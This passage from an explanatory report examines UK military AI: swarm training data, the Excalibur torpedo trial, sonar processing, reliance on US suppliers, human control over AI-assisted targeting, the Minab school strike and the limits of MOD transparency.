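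Training swarms to work at sea will probably be harder. The Ministry of Defence's press release suggested that swarms could hunt submarines in the North Atlantic, but neither the ministry nor Ukraine lists ships or submarines among the objects in the data, though the lists may be incomplete. A model that learned from fields and roads would have to cope with waves, glare and spray. Cameras are also of little use against deep submarines, which navies find mainly by sound. The Ukrainian archive contains some audio, according to UNIAN, but it is unlikely to include much sonar.

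The MOD has also been collecting its own data. In 2025 it ran a trial with land, sea and air equipment, partly to improve threat detection in "complex sea environments", according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*. Dstl has filmed military vehicles against different kinds of terrain, with camouflage and smoke.

A company could take a model trained on Ukrainian data and retrain it on a smaller set of pictures from Norway or the North Atlantic. This usually takes much less data than training a model from scratch, and it may be how British forces get the most from the Ukrainian platform. It wouldn't help much with submarines. The £20 million that the Defence Investment Plan sets aside for AI in underwater surveillance is more likely to produce useful software for that.

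## What does the AI partnership with the United States cover?

The partnership is supposed to help protect Britain's critical infrastructure, but the British government has not said which systems the two countries will build. Downing Street announced a torpedo firing alongside the partnership, and that trial is better documented. It was part of the AUKUS pact and mainly tested whether a British vessel could launch an American weapon.

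### What might the two offices do?

Taskforce RAID's partner, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has a similar job to the taskforce and has worked since 2022 to spread data tools and AI through the American forces. Downing Street did not disclose the partnership's budget, projects or dates, and it published no legal text. Such a text would normally settle whether engineers can share code and training data, who owns what they develop together, and whether one country can stop the other from exporting it. Without one, the partnership could involve anything from regular meetings to building a model together.

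The partnership's purpose is also a little vague. In the sentence Stan quoted from Burnham's speech, the only aim is to protect critical national infrastructure. In its press release, the UK government added deterrence and keeping both countries' technological edge, which could cover almost any military use of AI. Protecting infrastructure is not one of the taskforce's four problems. Intelligence fusion comes closest, because protecting an undersea cable largely means noticing one suspicious ship among thousands of ordinary ones.

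The government wants the results to be "trusted" and "interoperable". Suppose software on a British ship flags a vessel, with 80% confidence, as tampering with a cable. An American patrol aircraft's computers need to be able to read the report, and its crew needs to know how often an 80% score is right. If the British model is right eight times in ten when it gives that score, and the American model only six times in ten, a crew used to the American model could easily misjudge the report. The two countries would have to test their models on the same data, which is awkward when much of it is secret.

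### The torpedo firing

On 13 September, the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range near Kyle of Lochalsh, in north-west Scotland. The Plymouth company MSubs built Excalibur, which is 12 metres long and weighs 19 tonnes. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine*, the torpedo is almost half as long as the submarine and weighs 3,700 pounds (about 1.7 tonnes).

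Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, and the Mk 48 is too long for its payload bay. Engineers seem to have hung the torpedo in a cradle under the hull, judging by the video described in Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026). They also fitted what Shephard Media calls a specialist management system to fire and control the torpedo.

The US Navy called the launch a proof of concept for the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the two machines. Making these connections doesn't require AI. The cradle had to hold the torpedo and release it cleanly, the vessel had to supply power and data, and the torpedo had to accept commands from a computer its designers had never planned for.

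The torpedo was an inert exercise version that the navies could recover afterwards, according to Okdiario's *Primera vez para el Reino Unido y EEUU* (2026), a Spanish report based on both navies' statements. Downing Street's term "live firing" could therefore give the wrong impression. The firing was a first for Britain and the United States, but Ukraine has already used armed underwater drones against Russia's Black Sea Fleet, as Rafidiarimanda (2026) notes in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, from a newsletter about AUKUS.

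### How much did Excalibur do by itself?

Okdiario reported that neither navy has explained how Excalibur was controlled during the launch or whether the torpedo had a target. *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) says the torpedo was "fired remotely". That suggests a person gave the order, but the article doesn't say where the person was or how the order reached the vessel. The US Navy described Excalibur as autonomous, which may refer to its capabilities rather than how it operated during the launch.

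Excalibur can probably do some things without a pilot, since some of MSubs' other submersibles can operate autonomously, according to The Maritime Executive. Autonomy software can hold a depth and follow a route without being able to recognise an enemy submarine. The Mk 48 torpedo can home in on sound or take instructions through a wire that it trails behind it, so a person might order the launch and leave the steering to the torpedo. This part of the trial was not new, because homing torpedoes have existed since the Second World War.

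Remote control is much harder underwater than in the air because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. An operator can reach a submerged vessel only by cable, by sound, or through an aerial at the surface. All three are feasible on a test range with support boats nearby. In the middle of the Atlantic, a cable is impractical, sound carries little data and could reveal the vessel's position, and an aerial keeps the vessel near the surface.

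According to the UK government, operators in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's vessel Excalibur in British waters during an exercise called Talisman Sabre in August 2025. The operators were more than 10,000 miles from the vessel's home in Plymouth. The Maritime Executive found it unclear what technology they used. It would also help to know whether they steered the vessel continuously or sent it a route and waited, because only the second method would suit a vessel that has to stay hidden for days.

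Excalibur also carries an unusually accurate atomic clock, which should let it navigate underwater for longer without surfacing for a satellite fix. Its software has to make more decisions the longer it stays underwater.

### From AUKUS to Atlantic Bastion

Pillar 1 of AUKUS will provide nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. In May 2026, the three countries chose underwater drones as Pillar 2's "signature project". They want to develop sensors, weapons and other payloads that fit any of the three navies' vehicles. The Excalibur firing, which the US Navy had approved only in February, was an early step.

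Other AUKUS work is closer to the new partnership's stated purpose. In Exercise Lanternfish, which lasted six weeks off Australia in 2026, the three navies practised protecting seabed infrastructure and tried to join many kinds of autonomous vehicle into one surveillance network, according to Rafidiarimanda. AI would be most useful in a network like that, where it could help interpret all the reports.

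Project Scylla, also part of Pillar 2, is closer to entering service. In a 2025 Mediterranean trial, a British submarine launched a small underwater drone from a torpedo tube and recovered it. The Royal Navy (2025) wants such drones for reconnaissance, communications and seabed work. The MOD expects a first usable version on its Astute-class submarines in the 2026-27 financial year (Scott, *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability*). The drone carries out its mission by itself and returns to the tube, so it may be a better example of autonomy in the fleet than the torpedo launch.

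Britain's main use of this technology is Atlantic Bastion, a plan to combine crewed ships and submarines with uncrewed vehicles and sensors in the North Atlantic. The Royal Navy wants to use it to find Russian submarines and help protect undersea cables and pipelines. In September, Reuters reported that British, Norwegian and American forces had disrupted a Russian operation near Svalbard, according to London Business News' *British robot submarine fires torpedo in a chilling warning to Russia*. Russia had allegedly used deep-sea equipment there to practise attacks on cables that carry data from one of the world's largest satellite ground stations.

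Excalibur won't patrol those cables. When the Royal Navy named it in May 2025, it said the vessel was a demonstrator and would not perform operational duties. Its short endurance would also limit its patrols. Baird Maritime's *XV Excalibur* gives it a range of 1,000 nautical miles or five days at sea. If it took two days to reach its patrol area and two to return, it would have one day there, and the navy would need at least five vessels to keep one on watch. Atlantic Bastion will therefore probably need larger vehicles, bases closer to the patrol areas, or sensors that stay in place.

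### Why does sonar produce too much data?

Navies find submarines mostly by listening for them with underwater microphones, called hydrophones. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres through seawater, so hydrophones also pick up merchant ships, fishing boats, whales, rain and waves, all of which may be louder than a modern submarine.

Sonar systems use many hydrophones together. A sound reaches some hydrophones slightly before others, and a computer uses the differences in timing to work out the sound's direction. It then displays the sound from each direction as a moving chart of pitch against time. A pump or propeller turning at a steady speed appears as a line on the chart, and an analyst compares the pattern of lines with those of known vessels. This takes skill because layers of warm and cold water bend the sound, and the same submarine can look different from one day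 to the next.

A hydrophone that takes 10,000 readings a second, at three bytes each, records about 2.6 gigabytes a day. An array of 100 hydrophones records 260 gigabytes a day, and 50 such arrays record 13 terabytes. If each array listens in 20 directions, the network produces 1,000 charts around the clock. If one analyst could watch 20 charts at once, the navy would need 50 analysts on duty at all times, or roughly 240 across all shifts, and most of them would see no submarine for weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why adding sensors doesn't help much unless software does most of the monitoring.

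The software can learn from labelled recordings, much as a drone's software learns from labelled pictures. It can discard sounds that match ships broadcasting their positions and pass the rest to an analyst. It still needs a very low false-alarm rate. If it checked all 1,000 charts once a minute and raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, analysts would get 14,400 a day, or ten a minute. At 0.01%, they would get 144 a day, which a small team could handle.

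Getting the error rate that low without missing quiet submarines is hard, partly because there are few recordings to learn from. Russia's newest submarines spend much of their time trying not to be heard, and navies guard the recordings they have. This scarcity is a good reason to work with allies. In December 2023 the AUKUS defence ministers said in a joint statement that they would put common AI algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from one another's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop into the sea. Taskforce RAID has also worked on AI for underwater detection, so sonar would be a sensible first project for the new partnership, although neither government has named it as one.

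An uncrewed vehicle also cannot easily send its recordings ashore. At 10 kilobits a second, a fairly good rate for a sound link over a few kilometres, one array's daily recordings would take more than six years to transmit. So the vehicle has to analyse the sound on board and send a short message about anything suspicious. Analysts ashore might have to act on that message without hearing the recording, unless the software selects a few seconds of it to send as well. The MOD's £20 million for underwater AI is meant for this sort of data processing.

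### Does Britain depend too much on American technology?

The best argument for working with the United States is speed. The Excalibur trial took less than seven months from approval to launch, even though neither the vessel nor the torpedo was designed for it. Vice Admiral Seiko Okano, who runs the US Navy office that approved the project, said her side would not wait ten years for a single custom-made vehicle, Okdiario reported. Shared weapons also help in a long war. About half a dozen navies use the Mk 48, so a British vessel that could fire it might be able to restock from an ally. Britain has already made a similar gain with vehicles in the 2025 exercise with Excalibur, which Commodore Marcus Rose of the Royal Navy called "a big step forward" in operating uncrewed systems interchangeably with Australia.

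British defence programmes already involve a lot of American technology, and critics worry about who controls it once British forces rely on it. Examples include Google's secret cloud, Raytheon's training contract, Applied Intuition's work on swarms and L3Harris's role as a partner in Project Scylla. In September 2025 the MOD also announced a partnership with Palantir, whose software helps armed forces plan operations and choose targets. Some of these firms employ many people in Britain, but their parent companies are subject to American law.

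This matters more the faster a supplier could cause trouble, so the fear of an American "kill switch" is most reasonable for AI models that run on a supplier's own computers, where the company could cut off access in minutes. The fear is less reasonable for software that British forces run themselves, which would keep working but gradually go out of date without updates. It is less reasonable still for weapons. A torpedo in a British depot would still work the day after a quarrel with Washington, and the navy would have months or years before it ran short of parts.

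Britain would find it harder to take back data than equipment. If it supplied sonar recordings to help train an American model, it could not easily remove what the model had learned, and the recordings might also reveal how well British sensors work. Rules in the partnership on storage, training and reuse could protect against this, but the government hasn't published any.

Britain can have trouble getting access to American AI models even when the two governments are on good terms. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The MOD is counting on the institute to help it evaluate models quickly, but an agreement between two defence offices would not necessarily oblige a private company to provide them.

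The government's answer is to make suppliers easier to replace by using Arondite's harness and running open-weight models on computers in Britain. A foreign supplier could not switch these models off remotely. In New York, Burnham said that fundamental decisions about AI "must be taken by elected governments", but an elected government also sets American export rules, and British voters have no say in them. Open-weight models are a more convincing answer, provided they are good enough for the job.

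This approach will not help much under the sea, where replacing a supplier can mean replacing a vessel. For Project CUTLASS, the next stage of the torpedo work, the US Navy will use the Dive-XL, an underwater drone from the American company Anduril, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). Australia has already decided to invest up to A$1.7 billion in a fleet of Ghost Sharks, a related vehicle it developed with Anduril. By comparison, Excalibur is a single experimental vessel that cost an estimated £15.4 million.

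If both allies choose Anduril's designs, Britain will have a strong practical reason to buy them too, since shared payloads are easiest to fit to shared vehicles. It could instead order a successor to Excalibur from MSubs and keep more control over the design and software, but it would probably have to pay for much of the development itself. Rafidiarimanda, who is scathing about Britain's missed deadlines and funding gaps in AUKUS, thinks Pillar 2 as a whole is still an experiment in need of investment.

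## Who decides when AI is used to attack?

British policy keeps people responsible for every attack but doesn't require a person to approve each target. The MOD decides how much human involvement each weapon needs, and it does not appear to have published a minimum. In systems such as ASGARD, software recommends and an officer decides, so critics worry more that the officer won't have time to do anything but agree. Experiments and the recent war in Iran give that worry some support, although the war's worst known mistake began with an old error in a database.

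### What does British policy require?

The Ministry of Defence's standard position is that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, as Computer Weekly noted when it reported the ASGARD contracts. The second phrase comes from the ministry's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

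These two promises are nearly the same. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under that definition, a weapon that picks its own targets is not "fully autonomous" if the MOD considers the human involvement appropriate and someone is accountable for the result.

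Under the 2022 policy, that involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that a person sets beforehand. A commander might restrict a weapon to attacking tanks in one valley for one hour. That is a real decision, but the commander may not learn which vehicles the weapon attacked until afterwards.

Britain already has weapons that can fire without a person deciding on each shot. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun is an automatic air defence system, a type that can respond faster than a human operator, according to an earlier briefing by POST. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 km in five seconds, so a crew that had to discuss each shot would probably lose the ship. Few people object, because the gun fires at fast objects coming towards a warship, which rarely carry civilians.

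In May 2026, ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets, and some officials wanted to make human involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He denied that this contradicted government policy and said that some British missiles could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention, according to *Βρετανία* (2026), a summary in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

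Carns had a point, because the 2022 policy never required a person to choose every target. But making human involvement optional would be a big change, since the policy requires some in every case, even if a person only sets the limits. Officials cited competition as the reason. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that one official told the Financial Times that Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about having a human in the loop. That supports building weapons that keep working under jamming, but it doesn't show that dropping human involvement would make British weapons more effective.

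The government has not announced a change since. In April, Pollard told Parliament that the MOD "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reported in early December that he had repeated this position in a later answer and added that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force.

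### How is this different from "meaningful human control"?

In its May briefing on the Digital Targeting Web, POST wrote that Britain has a "meaningful human control" policy. Many campaigners use that phrase, but it is not the MOD's. It has no agreed definition, though its supporters usually mean that a person knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, has time to do so and can stop it.

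The Pentagon requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is far weaker than meaningful human control, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The British standard is similar, because the word "appropriate" in both lets the military decide how much control is needed.

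The table uses examples to show how the two standards differ. Its answers are interpretations, because neither standard lists permitted weapons.

| Situation | Context-appropriate human involvement | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down missiles automatically, and the crew can switch it off | Yes | Probably, because the crew know what it will fire at |
| A swarm without radio contact spends an hour searching empty tundra and attacks any tank it finds | Probably, if a commander set the limits | Disputed |
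| The same swarm spends a day searching farmland with villages | Possibly, if the MOD thinks the limits are tight enough | No, because nobody can check what has changed since launch |
| An officer has 20 seconds to approve each target that software suggests | Possibly, because the policy sets no minimum time | No, unless 20 seconds is enough to judge the target |

The MOD's phrase barely applies to the officer with 20 seconds, who is the most relevant example for ASGARD. The phrase covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets, whereas ASGARD's software leaves the attack to people. The policy on autonomous weapons therefore gives officers little guidance on how far to rely on a recommendation. The armed forces depend instead on the laws of war and the MOD's general rules on AI.

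Article 36, a British group that campaigns for stricter rules, complained in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that the government's position was indistinct and showed little sign of leadership. But it saw one advantage in the vagueness, since little in the policy would stop Britain from joining a stricter agreement later.

### What does the law require before an attack?

Breeze (2023) told a House of Lords inquiry, in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, in principle covers any AI that armed forces use in an armed conflict. The law has no special rules for AI. Attackers must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, whatever equipment they use.

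Suppose software reports a tank in a farmyard. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, so someone has to establish that the object is a tank and not a tractor, for example. AI can help a lot with this, but when tanks are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If a family lives 30 metres from a tank, software can estimate whether the blast would reach their house. It is much harder to calculate whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to the family. The answer could change if the tank were about to fire on a column of soldiers, or if it had broken down a week ago. Militaries can write guidance on this, but programmers have no accepted formula for weighing military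 advantage against harm to civilians.

Precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check the target and reduce the harm. The commander might use a smaller weapon or wait for the tank to leave the yard, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong. Because the duty depends on what is feasible, the law could become more demanding as technology improves. An attacker whose software can compare a target with last month's satellite pictures in two seconds would find it hard to argue that there was no time to check.

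These rules appear in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain has joined and the United States has not. The treaty requires attackers to presume that a school or a house is civilian if they are in doubt. Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

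Such a review suits a shell, which will behave much the same in ten years' time, but it is harder to apply to software that keeps changing. If engineers retrain a swarm's recognition model every six weeks, the lawyers may have approved a version that nobody uses any more. A full review of every update could take longer than the update stays useful. The MOD could instead set limits on error rates and on where the model may operate, and repeat the legal review whenever an update exceeds them, but it is not clear whether it does.

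Breeze also pointed out that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. Human rights law and other rules apply to AI used in law enforcement or other work outside a war. This may matter for the systems Britain wants for guarding its bases and undersea cables, since much of that work is done in peacetime.

### The MOD's own rules

The 2022 policy contains five ethical principles. Human-centricity means considering how an AI system affects people, including civilians. Responsibility means that an identifiable person must answer for what the system does. Understanding means that users should know roughly how it works and what its results mean. The fourth principle requires teams to look for and reduce bias and other sources of harm, and the fifth requires them to show that the system is reliable in the conditions where the forces will use it.

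Principles this broad are hard to test. The Ministry of Defence's rulebook, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), is meant to turn them into specific duties at each stage of a system's life. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists some of these duties. Teams have to include the risks of AI in their safety assessments and protect the system against hostile interference. Suppliers have to demonstrate their competence and document where their data came from. Documenting the data could be difficult for the companies that train models on Ukrainian footage, because they have no direct access to the videos.

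Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, told Parliament that all uses of AI in defence must address the safety, ethical and legal considerations in JSP 936. JSP 936 should therefore apply to ASGARD's recommendations, which the policy on autonomous weapons largely doesn't cover. *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (Ministry of Defence, 2025) reports that the MOD also has an ethics advisory panel. But the panel can only advise, and the MOD can rewrite JSP 936, an internal policy, without a vote in Parliament.

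More rules are supposed to follow. Burges Salmon noted that JSP 936 would get a second part with guidance. In the 10 June 2026 memo to all staff, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) promised a legal and ethical framework for AI and a "Defence Strategic Approach to AI". The government also promised frameworks on Dependable AI and Responsible Use in 2026. By early December, the MOD did not appear to have published any of the documents promised in 2026, though it may have issued some internally. Until it publishes them, the 2022 principles and the first part of JSP 936 remain the main public rules. Taskforce RAID has had its exemptions from normal controls since June, so its first projects could easily finish before the new framework exists.

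### What did the House of Lords recommend?

A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons and called its report *Proceed with Caution*. It wanted the government to define autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, improve how the MOD buys AI and give Parliament a proper chance to scrutinise the subject. It also asked ministers to lead efforts to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The committee did not oppose military AI as such, and POST noted that it thought combining people and AI effectively was essential both to benefit from the technology and to obey the law.

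Ministers replied in February 2024 that they were already being careful. In their *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, they wrote that adopting new technology was "not a new challenge for Defence" and that the MOD was assessing how its legal and safety rules might need to change. They declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, partly because a narrow one could soon become outdated. They also described maximising military capability as their priority, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*.

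The government was right that definitions age quickly, but without one Parliament can't easily tell whether a weapon breaks the policy, because the MOD decides both what the policy means and whether it has complied. JSP 936 came out nine months after the response and addressed some of the committee's concerns about procedure, but it did not settle how much control a person must have.

### Could approval become a formality?

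Critics of AI targeting usually begin with the number of targets. Software searches more sensor data than staff could, so it finds more possible targets, and commanders want to strike them before they move. Unless the headquarters gets more people, each officer has more decisions to make and less time for each. Officers also see that the software is usually right, so they get used to agreeing with it and eventually approve strikes without checking.

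ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American advocacy report, calls the result "rubber-stamping". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence* says swarms may soon contain too many fast-moving robots for anyone to control each one during combat, and suggests writing careful rules of engagement for the machines instead. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a description of the Digital Targeting Web in which AI manages the data under the supervision of "clever people", whose number matters a lot to the critics.

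Suppose a headquarters has six officers who review targets, and each spends ten hours a day on it. Together they have 3,600 minutes.

| Targets a day | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 hour |
| 600 | 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 72 seconds |
| 10,800 | 20 seconds |

One European general said he wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. Officers in Gaza reported spending about 20 seconds on a target identified by an algorithm, according to the War on the Rocks article that called for guardrails on British military AI. Israel denies the wider accusation that it knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths through its use of AI targeting.

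More staff would help, but if a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 600 targets a day would take 30 officers. Knighton wants smaller headquarters, so he would have to rely on software to shorten the review.

That is also the main reply to the critics. Officers spend part of the half hour on each target looking things up, which software can do almost instantly. If this cut the review to ten minutes without making it less thorough, the six officers could review 360 targets a day instead of 120. Software can also check every target the same way at four in the morning, when a tired officer might not.

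Whether this protects civilians depends on what one counts. Suppose 5% of the software's suggestions are wrong, and officers catch 90% of the mistakes when they have an hour per target but half when they have six minutes. In the last row, better software halves the share of wrong suggestions, and built-in checks help officers catch 90% of the mistakes again.

| | Suggestions a day | Wrong suggestions | Mistakes the officers miss |
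|---|---|---|---|
| Slow review | 60 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Fast review | 600 | 30 | 15 |
| Fast review with better software and checks | 600 | 15 | 1.5 |

The percentages are invented, but they show how both sides can be right. With the better software, an approved target is about half as likely to be a mistake as under the slow review, but the force approves ten times as many targets, so it makes five times as many mistakes a day. A supporter could answer that faster strikes might shorten the war, or replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. That may be true in some wars, but a commander can't assume it.

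### Do people trust the software too much?

The critics' argument also depends on a psychological claim that researchers have tested. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

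People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did describing the adviser as highly competent. This is a warning for the MOD, which told all its staff in June to use AI and take training within a year, because a short course might leave people with just enough knowledge to be overconfident. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so people who had chosen to learn about AI may have differed in other ways.

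*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes a second set of experiments, which had a more worrying result. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, decided which it was and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot commented on each choice, but its advice was random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

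The participants had only a glimpse of each image, so they had reason to feel unsure and look for help. Officers reviewing real targets have training, more information and legal advisers, and they know that people may die. But they may also have used software that was right hundreds of times, which would give them much better reason to trust it than the participants had to trust a robot that talked at random. Neither study measured what happens in a working headquarters. War on the Rocks is right that there is little public evidence on how well human review works in war.

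### What happened at Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Much of the account below therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

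The mistake began years before the war. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reported that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and that satellite pictures from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that staff reviewed the same building several more times in later years and nobody corrected the entry.

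American commanders used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a Zee News article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars. Officials said that some personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

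Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* (Paro and Yirak, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate.

It is fairly well established that an old database entry led to the strike. Haste and too much trust in Maven plausibly removed a chance to catch the error, but that claim rests on anonymous accounts. Nobody has shown publicly that AI chose the school. War on the Rocks reports that an algorithm identified the target, which goes further than the officials' account that staff expected the software to catch bad data.

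Minab supports both sides of the argument. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said this pace left staff less time to finalise each one, as the critics predict. But the slower reviews of earlier years had also missed the school, and a program that compared the database with recent pictures might have found it. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found anomalies.

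For Britain, the lesson about data is probably more urgent than the one about AI models. The MOD's computer systems are also fragmented, so a British analyst's warning could just as easily sit in a system that targeting staff never see. The Digital Targeting Web should reduce this risk if it connects these systems, but it could also spread a wrong entry to every headquarters and weapon faster.

A single strike can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more common, but figures from Somalia cover four years. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 strikes attributed to American forces in the two years before an early version of Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The number of civilian deaths it documented rose from at least 25 to at least 79, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that cites The Intercept. Documented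 deaths per 100 strikes rose from about 39 to about 52. But American commanders also loosened their targeting rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes during the same period, so the figures don't show that Maven caused the increase.

### What would make human control more than a formality?

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed. It recommends that allied governments agree now which judgments people must still make, and use the same technology to improve the checks. For example, software could make an officer look at a recent picture before approving a target, or show the evidence against a strike as prominently as the evidence for it. The MOD could also record how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject one. Commanders would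 have good reason to worry if officers approved 99.9% of suggestions in ten seconds each.

The earlier article in War on the Rocks recommends mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. It acknowledges that such rules could disadvantage a military against opponents without them. Testing is still probably worth some delay, because a system that quickly strikes the wrong targets also wastes missiles.

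The United States, Britain's closest ally, is moving towards less human involvement in targeting. The Straits Times reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Taskforce RAID will work with an American office that the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November and whose portfolio includes the Maven targeting software, according to Banner and Backbone. If British officers use American targeting software, they may get a system designed with less human involvement in mind. The MOD's rules would still apply to them, but adding a pause for review would be harder if the software was built to avoid one.

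An international treaty could set a common minimum. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks existing law already restricts autonomous weapons but that new binding rules are urgently needed. France, Germany and 40 other states declared that a draft requiring "appropriate human judgement and control" was ready for negotiation, but Britain did not join them, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. British governments had long argued that existing law was enough.

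The latest talks, in Geneva, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia blocked it, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the other countries that resisted it, Banner and Backbone reported. The states agreed to work by consensus, aiming for 2028, on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Pollard told Parliament that Britain had joined this consensus. His account and the diplomats' could both be true, because Britain could have resisted a stronger text and then accepted a weaker one.

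Even a binding treaty might not cover ASGARD. The working definition in Geneva covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Paro and Yirak point out that this excludes software like Maven, which only provides advice, no matter how little time a person has to consider it.

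## What is still secret, and who checks the programmes?

The MOD has described a few of its AI programmes in detail, but most remain unnamed. The two main lists that campaigners have published contain about 90 names. In April 2025 the defence minister Lord Coaker told Parliament that the department had over 400 AI-related projects and programmes. MPs, auditors and the Information Commissioner can each check part of this work, but none appears to publish regular results on how well the systems perform.

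### What the MOD chose to show in 2023

On 31 October 2023, the day before a global summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park, the MOD gave details of two AI projects. Chuter (2023) reported them in *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs*, a headline that could easily be mistaken for one from September 2026.

One was a five-day beach-landing exercise off Hampshire, led by Dstl. About 130 people, 13 vessels, several drones and a light aircraft took part, while more than 50 cameras and sensors recorded them. In one landing the participants came ashore together like a military unit, and in another they left their boats in disorder to add variety to the data. Dstl collected visual, infrared, sonar and radar data, and recorded the weather, the state of the sea and the position of each sensor. The MOD wanted to use the data to train AI to recognise objects such as other vessels, which the Ukrainian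 data may not cover. The exercise may have been an early part of WINTERMUTE, a series of trials whose third round, according to the UK government, also lasted five days and collected similar data at Portland Harbour.

The other project, Motherlode, predicts equipment failures in helicopters from past data on each aircraft and the conditions it flew in. For example, a Merlin that has spent months over salt water might need a new part sooner than one based inland. The MOD said that long problem-solving tasks now took seconds, and promised the full tool for all Royal Navy helicopters by the end of 2023. Chuter's report gives no figure for how many failures it predicted correctly. The Navy has since developed another AI tool, ADART, to find faults in its Merlins and Wildcats earlier, according to *Royal Navy develops AI tool to help detect helicopter faults earlier* (Chapman, 2026).

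Both projects were easy to publicise. Few people object to safer helicopters, and the landing exercise had only reached the stage of collecting data.

### The list of 73 projects

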